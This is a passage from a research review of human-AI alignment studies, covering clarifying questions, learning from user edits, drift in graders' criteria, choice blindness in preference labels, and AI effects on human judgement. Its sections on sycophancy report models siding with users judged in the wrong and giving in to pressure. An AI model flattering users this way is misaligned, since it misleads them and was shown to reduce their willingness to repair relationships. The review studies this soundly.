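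A judge that scored only immediate helpfulness rated the first reply higher. Scored on correctness alone, both replies got zero, because one contained faulty code and the other contained none. The question scored much higher when the evaluation included two or three further turns. Suppose that code written immediately ends up correct in 3 of 10 simulated continuations, and code written after a question in 6 of 10. If we subtract 0.05 for the extra reading the question requires, asking is worth 0.55 and answering immediately is worth 0.30, ignoring $J$. This is the value-of-asking calculation from assistance games, with probabilities estimated from simulated conversations.

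CollabLLM may ask some of its questions more because $J$ directly rewards engaging conversation than because the questions are useful. But Wu and colleagues also trained a version with the same three terms and no look-ahead, and it did worse on a document-editing task, so looking ahead seems to help beyond the effect of the terms themselves.

The model can still ask unnecessary clarifying questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions, compared with 16 percent for the original Llama-3.1-8B. But it answered only 72 percent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 percent.

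### What 201 writers made of it

In the user study, 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an AI assistant. Each worked with the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM, without knowing which. They first answered a few questions about their topic to form a rough idea of what to write, then conversed with the assistant for at least eight turns. They rated the interaction every three turns and the document at the end.

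CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time users spent by 10.4 percent compared with the original model. Fifty-seven percent of its users rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39 percent of the original model's users. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings fell for the original model and rose for the other two assistants.

People using a model that was only prompted to ask questions took longer than those using CollabLLM, and one participant complained that the prompted model kept asking the same things. Some participants also found that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

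This is better evidence than a simulation because real people had to tolerate the questions. However, the participants rated their own documents, and Wu and colleagues report no ratings from independent readers. The eight-turn minimum also kept people from stopping early, so the time savings may not apply to people who would have been content with a quick draft.

One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". If this experience was common, the model's questions helped people form their goals as well as communicate them. The training did not account for changing goals, because the simulated user had a fixed goal and the reward compared the result with a fixed reference. The study did not record participants' goals before and after, so it cannot show how much they changed.

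### Learning from what users rewrite

It is often easier to fix a text than to explain what is wrong with it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use those fixes as feedback. Their method, CIPHER, leaves the model's weights alone and stores short descriptions of the user's preferences, much like an assistant's saved memory:

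1. When a request arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier requests and combines the preferences it stored with them.
2. The model writes a reply with the combined preference in its prompt.
3. The user edits the reply. The cost is the number of tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced.
4. If the edit was large, the model compares the two versions and writes a preference that would explain the change. If it was small, the system keeps the preference it used.

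For example, the model summarised an encyclopaedia article about the Dominican province of Puerto Plata in several paragraphs. The user replaced them with a list of short entries, such as the capital, the founding date and the neighbouring provinces. For articles of this kind, CIPHER eventually stored the preference "Concise and factual writing style, bullet-point formatting". The user actually preferred bullet points, brevity and parallel structure, so the description missed only the parallel structure.

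A user who edits a draft into a list might want lists everywhere, or only in notes on reference articles. In the experiments, the preferred style depended on the type of document, which the system had to infer. A simpler method that inferred one preference for all documents from the first five edits did worse than no learning in the summary task, though its results varied widely between runs. CIPHER reduced total editing over 200 rounds by about a third for summaries and 73 percent for emails. An assistant that knew the true preferences would have reduced it by 86 and 94 percent, respectively.

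GPT-4 played the user throughout, and the checks with people were small. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the best rival method's. Three others edited summaries to fit a style the researchers gave them. They left 60 percent of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77 percent of those written with the true preference. Nobody edited to their own taste, so the study shows that the method can recover a stated style but not that it can discover what a real person likes.

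### Edits as training data

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026), a successor with some of the same contributors, uses edits to train the model's weights. It points out that one edit contains three kinds of feedback. The edited text is an example to imitate, the original and edited texts form a comparison in which the edited version is preferred, and the amount of editing is a penalty that the model should reduce.

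Which kind works best depends on how thoroughly people edit. Misra and colleagues simulated users who fixed everything they disliked and others who fixed only some of it each time. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each group's edits, then tested it on 200 new requests from a user who fixed everything. The table shows the amount of editing still needed, relative to the length of the model's reply:

| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
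|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training run | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch between the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitating partial edits hardly helped with summaries, because the model learned to write half-corrected text. Learning from comparisons only requires the edited version to be better than the original. Neither method was reliable alone, and the two combinations of them had the smallest worst-case losses.

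The theory behind these methods assumes that edits lead towards a fixed destination. If $\pi$ is the distribution of the model's replies, $q \circ \pi$ the distribution after editing and $\pi^\star$ the ideal, then

$$\|\,q \circ \pi - \pi^\star\,\| \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,\|\,\pi - \pi^\star\,\|$$

where $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that an edit produces the best possible reply. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, each round of editing at least halves the distance, and three rounds leave at most an eighth of it. But this works only if $\pi^\star$ stays still. A user who sees a bullet-point summary and decides that they preferred paragraphs has moved it.

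Some newer systems can follow changes in a user's preferences to a degree. *Promptile* (2026) describes a tool that suggests fragments of a user's earlier prompts and records whether the user accepts, rejects or rewrites them. If the user repeatedly rewrites a stored preference, the tool saves the new version and suggests it first next time.

Predicting which changes users will request is harder. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) tested whether language models could predict users' next edit request in WildChat conversations, and found that some requests are inherently difficult to foresee from the conversation so far. This may be because some users had not decided what they wanted until they read the output.

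### Criteria that form during grading

Terry and colleagues treat helping the user judge a result as one of three alignment objectives. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often work out what they want while judging the output, rather than beforehand, and named this criteria drift.

Researchers studied EvalGen, a tool for developers who need to check more model outputs than they can read. The tool suggests criteria for judging the outputs and generates several automatic tests for each criterion. The developer gives some outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool keeps the tests that agree best with those grades.

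Nine practitioners who had built products with language models used the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They were asked to check a model that picked out well-known people, places and other entities from 100 tweets. Six started with the tool's suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion and then asked for suggestions, and two graded some outputs first.

The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading gave them new criteria and changed how they interpreted the old ones. One participant who graded first discovered rules that the original prompt lacked. Another, who started with the criteria, regretted it and said, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first". Those who graded first also kept refining their criteria afterwards. Several people changed earlier grades.

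Changes in a grader's standards undermine the usual practice of collecting grades first and fitting a test to them afterwards. Suppose a developer accepts a flaw in the first ten outputs and rejects the same flaw in the next ten. No consistent test can agree with all 20 grades, and the one that agrees with most of them may match neither standard. When Shankar and colleagues asked participants whether the final tests matched their grades, the answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8.

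The study is good evidence that criteria drift occurs, but weak evidence about how common or large it is. The nine participants had responded to a Twitter post about this problem, and they worked on someone else's task. Most saw criteria written by a language model before they graded anything, so some of the drift may have come from the suggestions rather than the outputs. Three participants found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind at once, so some corrected grades may have been slips rather than changes of mind. The researchers did not count the two separately.

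### Swapped choices

Standards can change during grading. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wenbin Wu, 2026) tested whether each single choice still reflects a definite preference, using the choice-blindness method from psychology. The experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for the one they rejected, then asks them to explain their choice. In the original choice-blindness study, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13 percent of the swaps.

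Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person picked the better answer in each of 20 pairs of AI answers from a public RLHF dataset. In half of the trials, a second page showed one answer, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. In four of these trials per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus as the morning star. The second page showed an answer in which Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

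The explanations were more varied than the headline figure suggests:

| What the explanation referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| Something in the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Something in the answer on the page | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

More explanations matched the original choice than the swapped answer, which suggests that many participants still remembered something of what they had liked. Language models sorted the explanations, with some manual checking. The page showed only one answer, without its original label, so participants could not compare the two answers again.

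More importantly, the swaps occurred after participants had made their choices, which a real RLHF system would have recorded correctly. The experiment therefore does not show that 91 percent of ratings are wrong, or even that people would choose differently if they saw the same pair again, a question Wu leaves for future work. But it does suggest that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a firm preference. An assistant that asks a user to confirm a saved note may have the same problem, since the user might well agree with an incorrect note.

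Wu also tested how unreliable choices would affect training by reversing some of the labels in the dataset and training reward models on the result. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved when about 16 percent of labels were reversed for a small model, and 33 percent for a larger one. The usual check, how often the model scores the preferred answer higher, showed little of this decline. For the small model, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels reversed, and 4.5 points with 30 percent.

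Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the clearest difference left most of the signal intact, while reversing the 30 percent with the smallest difference nearly destroyed it. People are probably least certain about the close pairs, but the human experiment didn't measure the error rate for them. The two experiments together therefore don't provide an estimate of how much damage unstable preferences do in practice.

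Replacing people with language models would bring a different weakness, because models can give in to pressure. When Wu calmly but falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost never accepted the claim. But when the message disagreed with their choice and urged them to reconsider, the median model gave in 91 percent of the time.

### The same idea, three weeks later

Asking people for ratings twice is a direct way to find out whether the ratings are stable. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two sessions, with a median gap of 23 days. Each session included six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper in the participant's field. The published idea was the same both times, but the participants did not know it would return. They rated every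 idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

The average score of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, but this is weak evidence of a general shift because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01. The evidence that individuals were inconsistent is much stronger. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if everyone had given the same score twice, was 0.59. The researchers calculated that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points on the 0-to-10 scale before anyone could be confident that the change was more than ordinary variation.

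What the participants valued seemed to change less. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of the eight qualities contributed to the overall score and found no significant change between sessions. The word "drift" in their title therefore covers something different from criteria drift. Shankar's participants added and redefined criteria, while these researchers apparently kept their criteria and applied them inconsistently. (A study of this size could still have missed moderate changes in the weights.)

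The study also tested what happens when a system treats the first ratings as a fixed target. Each participant's AI ideas came from a pool of 100. After the first session, Zhang and colleagues fitted an automatic evaluator to the human ratings and used it to pick the six ideas for the second session. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first six, but the score of the unchanged idea had risen by 0.44 points. Subtracting each participant's change on that idea turned the gain into a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

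So the study didn't demonstrate a benefit from the fitted evaluator, although a modest one remains possible. The correction relies on a single repeated idea per person and is about as noisy as the ratings. In a separate group of 24 researchers, who rated all seven ideas twice, scores rose by only 0.13 points, with an interval that again included zero. The study therefore doesn't establish that judges became more generous, but such a shift can make a system appear to improve, and nobody would notice it without a repeated item.

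### How researchers notice and repair misalignment

Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 researchers from several disciplines to keep a diary of their own work with language models, rather than giving them something to rate as the earlier studies did. For two weeks, the participants noted when a reply did not fit the situation, what they did about it and whether that worked. They then discussed the entries in four workshops of about three hours each.

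Many entries described plain failures, such as invented sources or code that the model called "bulletproof" but that did not work. Others described assumptions that users recognised only when they saw the reply. One participant asked about movements against slavery, noticed that most of the material was American, and realised that the request had been very broad. Another participant, a researcher, asked for advice on a study of people in distress. The model recommended including people in the middle of a mental health crisis, which the researcher considered unethical.

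Most participants who tried to repair a bad reply reworded the request or added examples, and one wrote angrily to the model. Participants with more technical experience tried more strategies, such as starting a new conversation so that earlier mistakes would not affect the next answer. One person spent longer prompting the model for a drawing than it would have taken to draw it by hand. Another had no interest in learning to write better prompts.

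Workshop participants were asked what they would rather do. Some wanted to adjust the model more precisely, with sliders for competing values or a way to rewind the conversation. Others wanted to see first how the model had understood them, for example on a map showing which parts of the world an answer drew on. One group proposed a shared library of good prompts and limits on daily use. Several also thought that not using the model was a reasonable response to misalignment, especially where ethics or care for vulnerable people was at stake.

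A user who closes the window leaves no edit, complaint or rating, so the data for any method that learns from feedback may leave out the people who object most strongly. A developer could then see satisfaction rise because dissatisfied users had left.

Arzberger and colleagues recruited participants through their own academic networks and asked them to report misaligned moments, so the diaries cannot show how often such moments occur. A few participants reported none. Nobody built or tested the proposed tools. The diaries are most useful for showing why a reply was wrong for a particular person and what that person would have liked to do about it, which ratings omit.

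### Telling learning from error

When a person grades the same output differently the second time, they may have learned something or made a mistake. If a developer on EvalGen's tweet task realises that job titles shouldn't count as entities, the earlier grades are out of date, and the system should replace them. If the developer instead overlooked something in one round, both grades contain information, and the system should average them.

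Averaging can help a lot when the variation is random. With the reliability of 0.59 that Zhang and colleagues found, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings gives

$$\frac{k \times 0.59}{1 + (k-1) \times 0.59}$$

which is about 0.74 for two ratings and 0.81 for three. But if the person has learned something, averaging mixes a good standard with one they have abandoned.

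Regrading earlier items can help to separate learning from slips. Suppose the developer grades 20 outputs and then decides that job titles don't count. The system mixes the same 20 outputs in with new ones and hides the earlier grades. If five of them contain job titles, learning should change those five from good to bad and leave the other 15 alone. If instead the standard never changed but 10 percent of all grades are slips, the two rounds would disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent, of the items. That is about four of the 20, close to the five changed by learning, but these changes would be scattered, and some would be from bad to good.

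A third round of grading makes it clearer whether a grade changed because of a slip or because the developer learned something. A slip is equally likely to have happened in either of the first two rounds, so the third grade will match the second only half the time. If the developer learned something, it will match about nine times in ten.

This test is easier to interpret if people write down their criteria and save each new version. Wu recommends making annotators state their criteria before they choose. Shankar's participants could not have stated all of theirs in advance, so the first version should be a record to compare with later ones, not a rule the user must follow. To check for a general change in how generously people rate, Zhang and colleagues recommend including unchanged items in every round and reporting how consistently people rate them.

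Screen design can also reduce errors. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Danqing Shi, 2026) describes a tool that breaks two long answers into separate claims and links the ones that correspond, so that raters are less likely to miss a difference. Another tool groups similar behaviours of a trained program and marks the comparisons the rater has already made. These marks may prevent accidental contradictions, but they could also encourage raters to repeat an old choice to be consistent. In a regrading test, it would be better to show raters their earlier grades only after they submit the new ones, and then ask about the differences.

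However, researchers cannot tell from regrading alone whether a user has learned something or the AI has persuaded them to accept a lower standard. In both cases, the new grades will follow a clear rule and last through a third round. Where an outside check exists, it can settle the question, such as testing whether a to-do app keeps its tasks after the user closes the page. For questions of taste or opinion, researchers need a comparison group that judged the same items without having used that AI.

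## Experiments on how AI changes people's judgement

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. The experiments tested what happens when a model learns a slight bias from one group of people and another group then works with the model.

In their main task, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces came from a set of 50 that ranged in steps from fully sad to fully happy, so the researchers knew the right answer. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad. The experiment had three stages:

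1. Fifty people judged 100 arrays each. They called 53 percent of them more sad.
2. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. It classified 65 percent as more sad.
3. Fifty new people judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9 percent more sad. They then judged another 300. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own.

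When the network's answer differed from theirs, participants changed their answers 33 percent of the time. In a separate test without a partner, people changed 4 percent of their answers.

The more important result is that participants increasingly chose "more sad" in their first answer to each array, which they gave before they saw the network's. The share of "more sad" first answers averaged 56.3 percent over the 300 trials, rising from 50.7 percent in the first of six blocks to 61.4 percent in the last. Participants could not have copied these answers, so they must have picked up the bias from earlier trials. It is less clear whether the faces looked sadder to them or they only answered "more sad" more readily when unsure.

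### Why noisy answers make a bias larger

The network had no strong leaning of its own. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on the correct answers, it classified 96 percent of new arrays correctly and showed almost no bias. They then varied the labels to find out where the extra bias came from:

| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | Bias in the labels (points) | Bias in the network's answers (points) |
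|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers, with 3 percent switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers, slightly more of them "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The last row is the easiest to explain. If the labels are random, the faces don't help to predict them, so a network can't be expected to do better than always answering "more sad", which matches 53 percent of the labels.

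The participants' answers were noisy but not random. Suppose people call a perfectly balanced array sad 53 percent of the time, and this share falls by 1 point for each step towards happiness. Most people will then call an array sad even when it is slightly happy, as long as it is less than three steps past the balanced point. The network has to give one answer per array and learns to give the more common one, so it calls all of these arrays sad, even though people were almost evenly split. If people were more accurate and the share fell by 10 points per step, the majority would switch to "happy" within a third of a step. The same 3-point bias therefore moves the network's dividing line much further when the labels are noisy.

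The network was still slightly more accurate than the people it had learned from (66 percent compared with 63). Its accuracy and bias together imply that it correctly classified about 81 percent of the sad arrays but only 51 percent of the happy ones. A participant who followed it could become slightly more accurate but much more biased. Glickman and Sharot point out that it can be rational to learn from an AI that seems better at the task.

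### Human partners and false labels

Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain with people in place of the network. In the second stage, 50 people studied arrays alongside the first group's answers, then judged ten new arrays alone. They classified 54.8 percent of these as "more sad", which was not significantly different from the first group's 53 percent. When new participants saw the second group's answers, their own answers stayed close to the baseline.

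The human partners' answers were less biased than the network's, and participants also knew that the answers came from people. To separate the effect of bias from the effect of the perceived source, the researchers misled two more groups of 50 participants about where the answers came from.

| Real source of the answers | Stated source | "More sad" first answers, first → last block | Answers changed after a disagreement |
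|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% → 61.4% | 32.7% |
| Network | Another person | 50.5% → 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 49.0% → 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | Another person | 51.5% on average, no trend | 11.3% |

The stated source of the answers mattered most for whether people changed their minds. When shown the same answers, people changed their minds two to three times as often if they believed the answers came from an AI. The bias they learned depended on both the label and the answers, and was largest when an AI's answers were correctly labelled. But the AI's answers were probably both more consistent and more biased than people's, and the design cannot separate the effects of these two properties.

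### Accurate programs and biased images

Working with an AI can also improve people's judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's tasks, 120 people watched a cloud of moving dots and estimated what percentage moved from left to right. They worked with three simple programs in turn. One always gave the correct percentage, one gave answers that were about 25 points too high on average, and one made large random errors in both directions. Before each program's answer appeared, participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight the program should have.

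With the accurate program, participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased program, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The erratic program had no significant effect on either measure. The changes were larger in follow-up experiments, in which 50 people worked with only one program and for longer. The accurate program reduced their error by 3.6 points, and the biased program gave them a bias of 5.0 points, about a fifth of the program's own bias.

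Participants reported that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. Participants who did not notice the biased program's influence would have had little reason to correct for it.

A third experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers requested photos of a financial manager, 85 percent showed white men, although men of all races make up fewer than half of financial managers in the United States. Participants picked, from six faces that differed in race and gender, the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They picked white men 32.4 percent of the time before seeing a series of the generated images, each for 1.5 seconds, and 38.2 percent of the time afterward. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4 to 27.3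 percent.

This task is more realistic than judging dots or arrays of faces, but the result is harder to interpret because the question has no definite right answer and some participants may have taken the images as a hint about which answer the researchers expected. The experiment also doesn't show whether the change lasted beyond the session.

### No model learned from the changed participants

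Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop in which small errors grow. Their experiments are good evidence for two parts of this loop: a network can amplify a bias in people's answers, and other people can learn the amplified bias from the network. But they did not retrain any model on answers from the participants whose judgement had changed. They trained the network once, on the first group's answers. The three dot programs followed fixed rules, and Stable Diffusion stayed the same.

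It is therefore unknown whether the bias would keep growing. A network trained on the last block, with 61 percent "more sad" answers, might well end up more biased than one trained on the original 53 percent. But people's own bias faded with practice. The first group called 56.7 percent of arrays "more sad" in their first block and 51.9 percent after that, and the third group's early bias also disappeared before they met the network. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the learned bias lasts. If it fades in the same way once people stop seeing the network's answers, a developer who collected new labels a week later might find little of it left.

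A full test would train a second network on the third group's answers, show its output to a fourth group, and continue for several rounds. It would also need a parallel chain in which every network is trained on the original answers, to separate the effect of retraining from ordinary variation between groups. Only such a test could reveal anything like the runaway growth in the lock-in theorem.

### Adapting words to a partner

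People may also change how they communicate when their partner is an AI. *Human Alignment* (Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a game in which two players write a word at the same moment, see both words, and try again until they write the same one. Players may not reuse a word. In one game, a person began with "sunshine" and GPT-4o with "cellar". Five rounds later they wrote "hatch" and "attic", and then both wrote "door".

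Twenty people played 16 games each, with either another person or GPT-4o as their partner. In half of the games, the researchers misled them about which it was. Successful games took an average of 6.4 rounds with a human partner and 8.4 with GPT-4o. The success rates, 78 percent with a human and 72 percent with GPT-4o, did not differ significantly. The partner's stated identity made no measurable difference.

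The team also used a database of word associations to score how closely each word was linked to the earlier ones. People's words were less closely linked to their partner's previous word when the partner was GPT-4o. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that players noticed the model choosing words close to theirs, so they stayed near their own words and let the model adjust. That is possible, but players who had noticed this should have described the model's strategy differently from a person's, and they did not. The score could also have dropped because the model's words were harder to build on. The statistical tests compared individual games, but the same 20 people played all 228, so the evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests.

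Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, ran a larger experiment with a newer model, GPT-5. Partners took turns describing abstract figures so that the other could pick the right one from a grid of ten. Each figure came up five times, so a pair could settle on a short name such as "the ice skater".

Over the five rounds, pairs of people improved their accuracy from 81 to 93 percent and shortened their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 copies went from 56 to 99 percent but still used 56 words at the end. Mixed pairs started at 54 percent and reached only about 70, with descriptions of around 30 words. People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, while GPT-5 tended to list geometric shapes. People reused more of a description's wording if it had worked before. GPT-5 did the same with another copy of itself, but not to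 any significant degree when describing figures to a person.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use short comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. Descriptions in mixed pairs became as short as those between people. Accuracy improved somewhat but remained well below that of human pairs, so style was only part of the problem. The researchers think people and the model also interpret the figures differently.

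Matching a partner's vocabulary seems to be easier than agreeing on what the words refer to. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) measured how much speakers in recorded conversations adopt the types of word their partners use. It found that ChatGPT users did this about as much as people talking to each other, and that ChatGPT did it about twice as much as its users.

### Advice that takes the user's side

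In the face and dot tasks, the researchers knew the right answer. Personal advice is harder to check, and a user may not realise that it is one-sided. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared how often 11 leading models and people approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models approved 49 percent more often. When given 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

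The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined being in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower the groups with the sycophantic AI scored on seven-point scales:

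| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a human or AI as the stated source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. Cheng and colleagues also had people write to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who used the sycophantic AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

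Neither the tone of the reply nor its stated source significantly affected either outcome in the table. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. This differs from the face task, where the AI label made people abandon their own answer more often. One possible reason is that people in the face task needed a reason to trust their partner before giving up their own answer, whereas they can accept a sycophantic reply without giving up their view.

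Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were about 13 percent more willing to return to the same source. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would therefore reinforce the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

The main weakness is that one AI approved and the other disapproved, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism. The conflicts may also have been unusually open to interpretation. In a preprint of the work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they sought ambiguous, fairly low-stakes situations for the live conversations.

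These experiments mostly measured what people intended to do, but there is some evidence that people act on what an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes. But in an experiment by Landes and colleagues, few people adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

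### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI at all. All three versions ran on GPT-4o. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose personal topics on which uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

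The table compares the sycophantic AI with the neutral one, with effect sizes in standard deviations. An effect size of 0.2 means that a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other group about 56 percent of the time.

| Outcome | Effect of the sycophantic AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
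| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |

Of the four primary outcomes the team had named in advance, only the inclination to ask the AI changed significantly, and participants were still slightly more inclined to ask friends and family than the AI. The finding on social satisfaction came from a measure registered as exploratory, and the groups' averages were close (5.51 and 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The sycophantic AI also had no distinct effect on emotional well-being.

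Participants felt better understood by the sycophantic AI as the weeks went by, even though it erased its record of each conversation before the next. The AI could not adapt to them from one conversation to the next, so the trend reflects a change in the users. The trial did not test an assistant with saved memory, which might produce a stronger effect.

The neutral comparison also helps to interpret the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging AI, but not more than those with the neutral one. In another experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Criticism may therefore explain much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues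 measured, but this is uncertain because the two teams asked different questions. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often read neutral replies as approval, which would make the effect of sycophancy look smaller when it is compared with a neutral AI.

Letting users choose may not solve the problem. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that their preferred version understood them best, but not more likely to say that its advice was the most useful.

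### A month of daily use

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, studied loneliness and dependence rather than judgement, but their trial shows how hard it is to measure slow changes. The team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. It randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice).

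The differences between these groups were small. With time of use held constant, people who used the neutral voice or the more humanlike, expressive voice ended the month slightly less lonely than those who typed (by 0.04 and 0.03 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 4). They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (by 0.07 and 0.11, on a scale from 1 to 5). People given personal topics were slightly lonelier (by 0.03) and slightly less dependent (by 0.06) than those who chose their own topics.

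Holding time constant is questionable because the voices led people to talk for longer. Daily use averaged 4.4 minutes with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. If longer use is harmful, this adjustment leaves some of the harm the voices cause out of the estimate.

People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and were more dependent on it. But they chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but a bad month may have made some people both feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. The team's preregistered questions, set out in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), compare the assigned voices and topics, where randomisation gives some protection against this problem. In *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly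 Accessible Generative AI*, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) also caution that the results do not establish that the chatbot caused these outcomes, and call for independent long-term studies.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, but these changes could be due to holidays or the season.

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-chosen exposure by assigning the exposure themselves. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment with 20 daily sessions in which researchers adjusted the model's internals to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect on emotional well-being, and they cite this experiment among several of similar length with consistent findings.

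Trials of three or four weeks may miss changes that take months. Longer studies tend to be small. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) mentions one that followed just 28 new users of the companion app Replika for 12 weeks with surveys and interviews.

### Learning when the right answer is known

The accurate program in the dot task helped people partly because its answers were always correct, so participants could compare each estimate with the truth. Outcome feedback, which means telling people the correct answer after each case, would have allowed much the same comparison. It also lets people find out when an AI is wrong, but few experiments provide it.

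Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies of people who made decisions with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues had earlier analysed the same studies and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Berger and colleagues suspected that the participants had too little chance to learn. The typical study had one session with 30 cases, no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in any condition. They also cite an earlier survey by Lai and colleagues, which found such feedback in only 6 of 124 studies.

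They measured how far each combination of person and AI did better or worse than the stronger of the two alone, again in standard deviations:

| Studies | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Those in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

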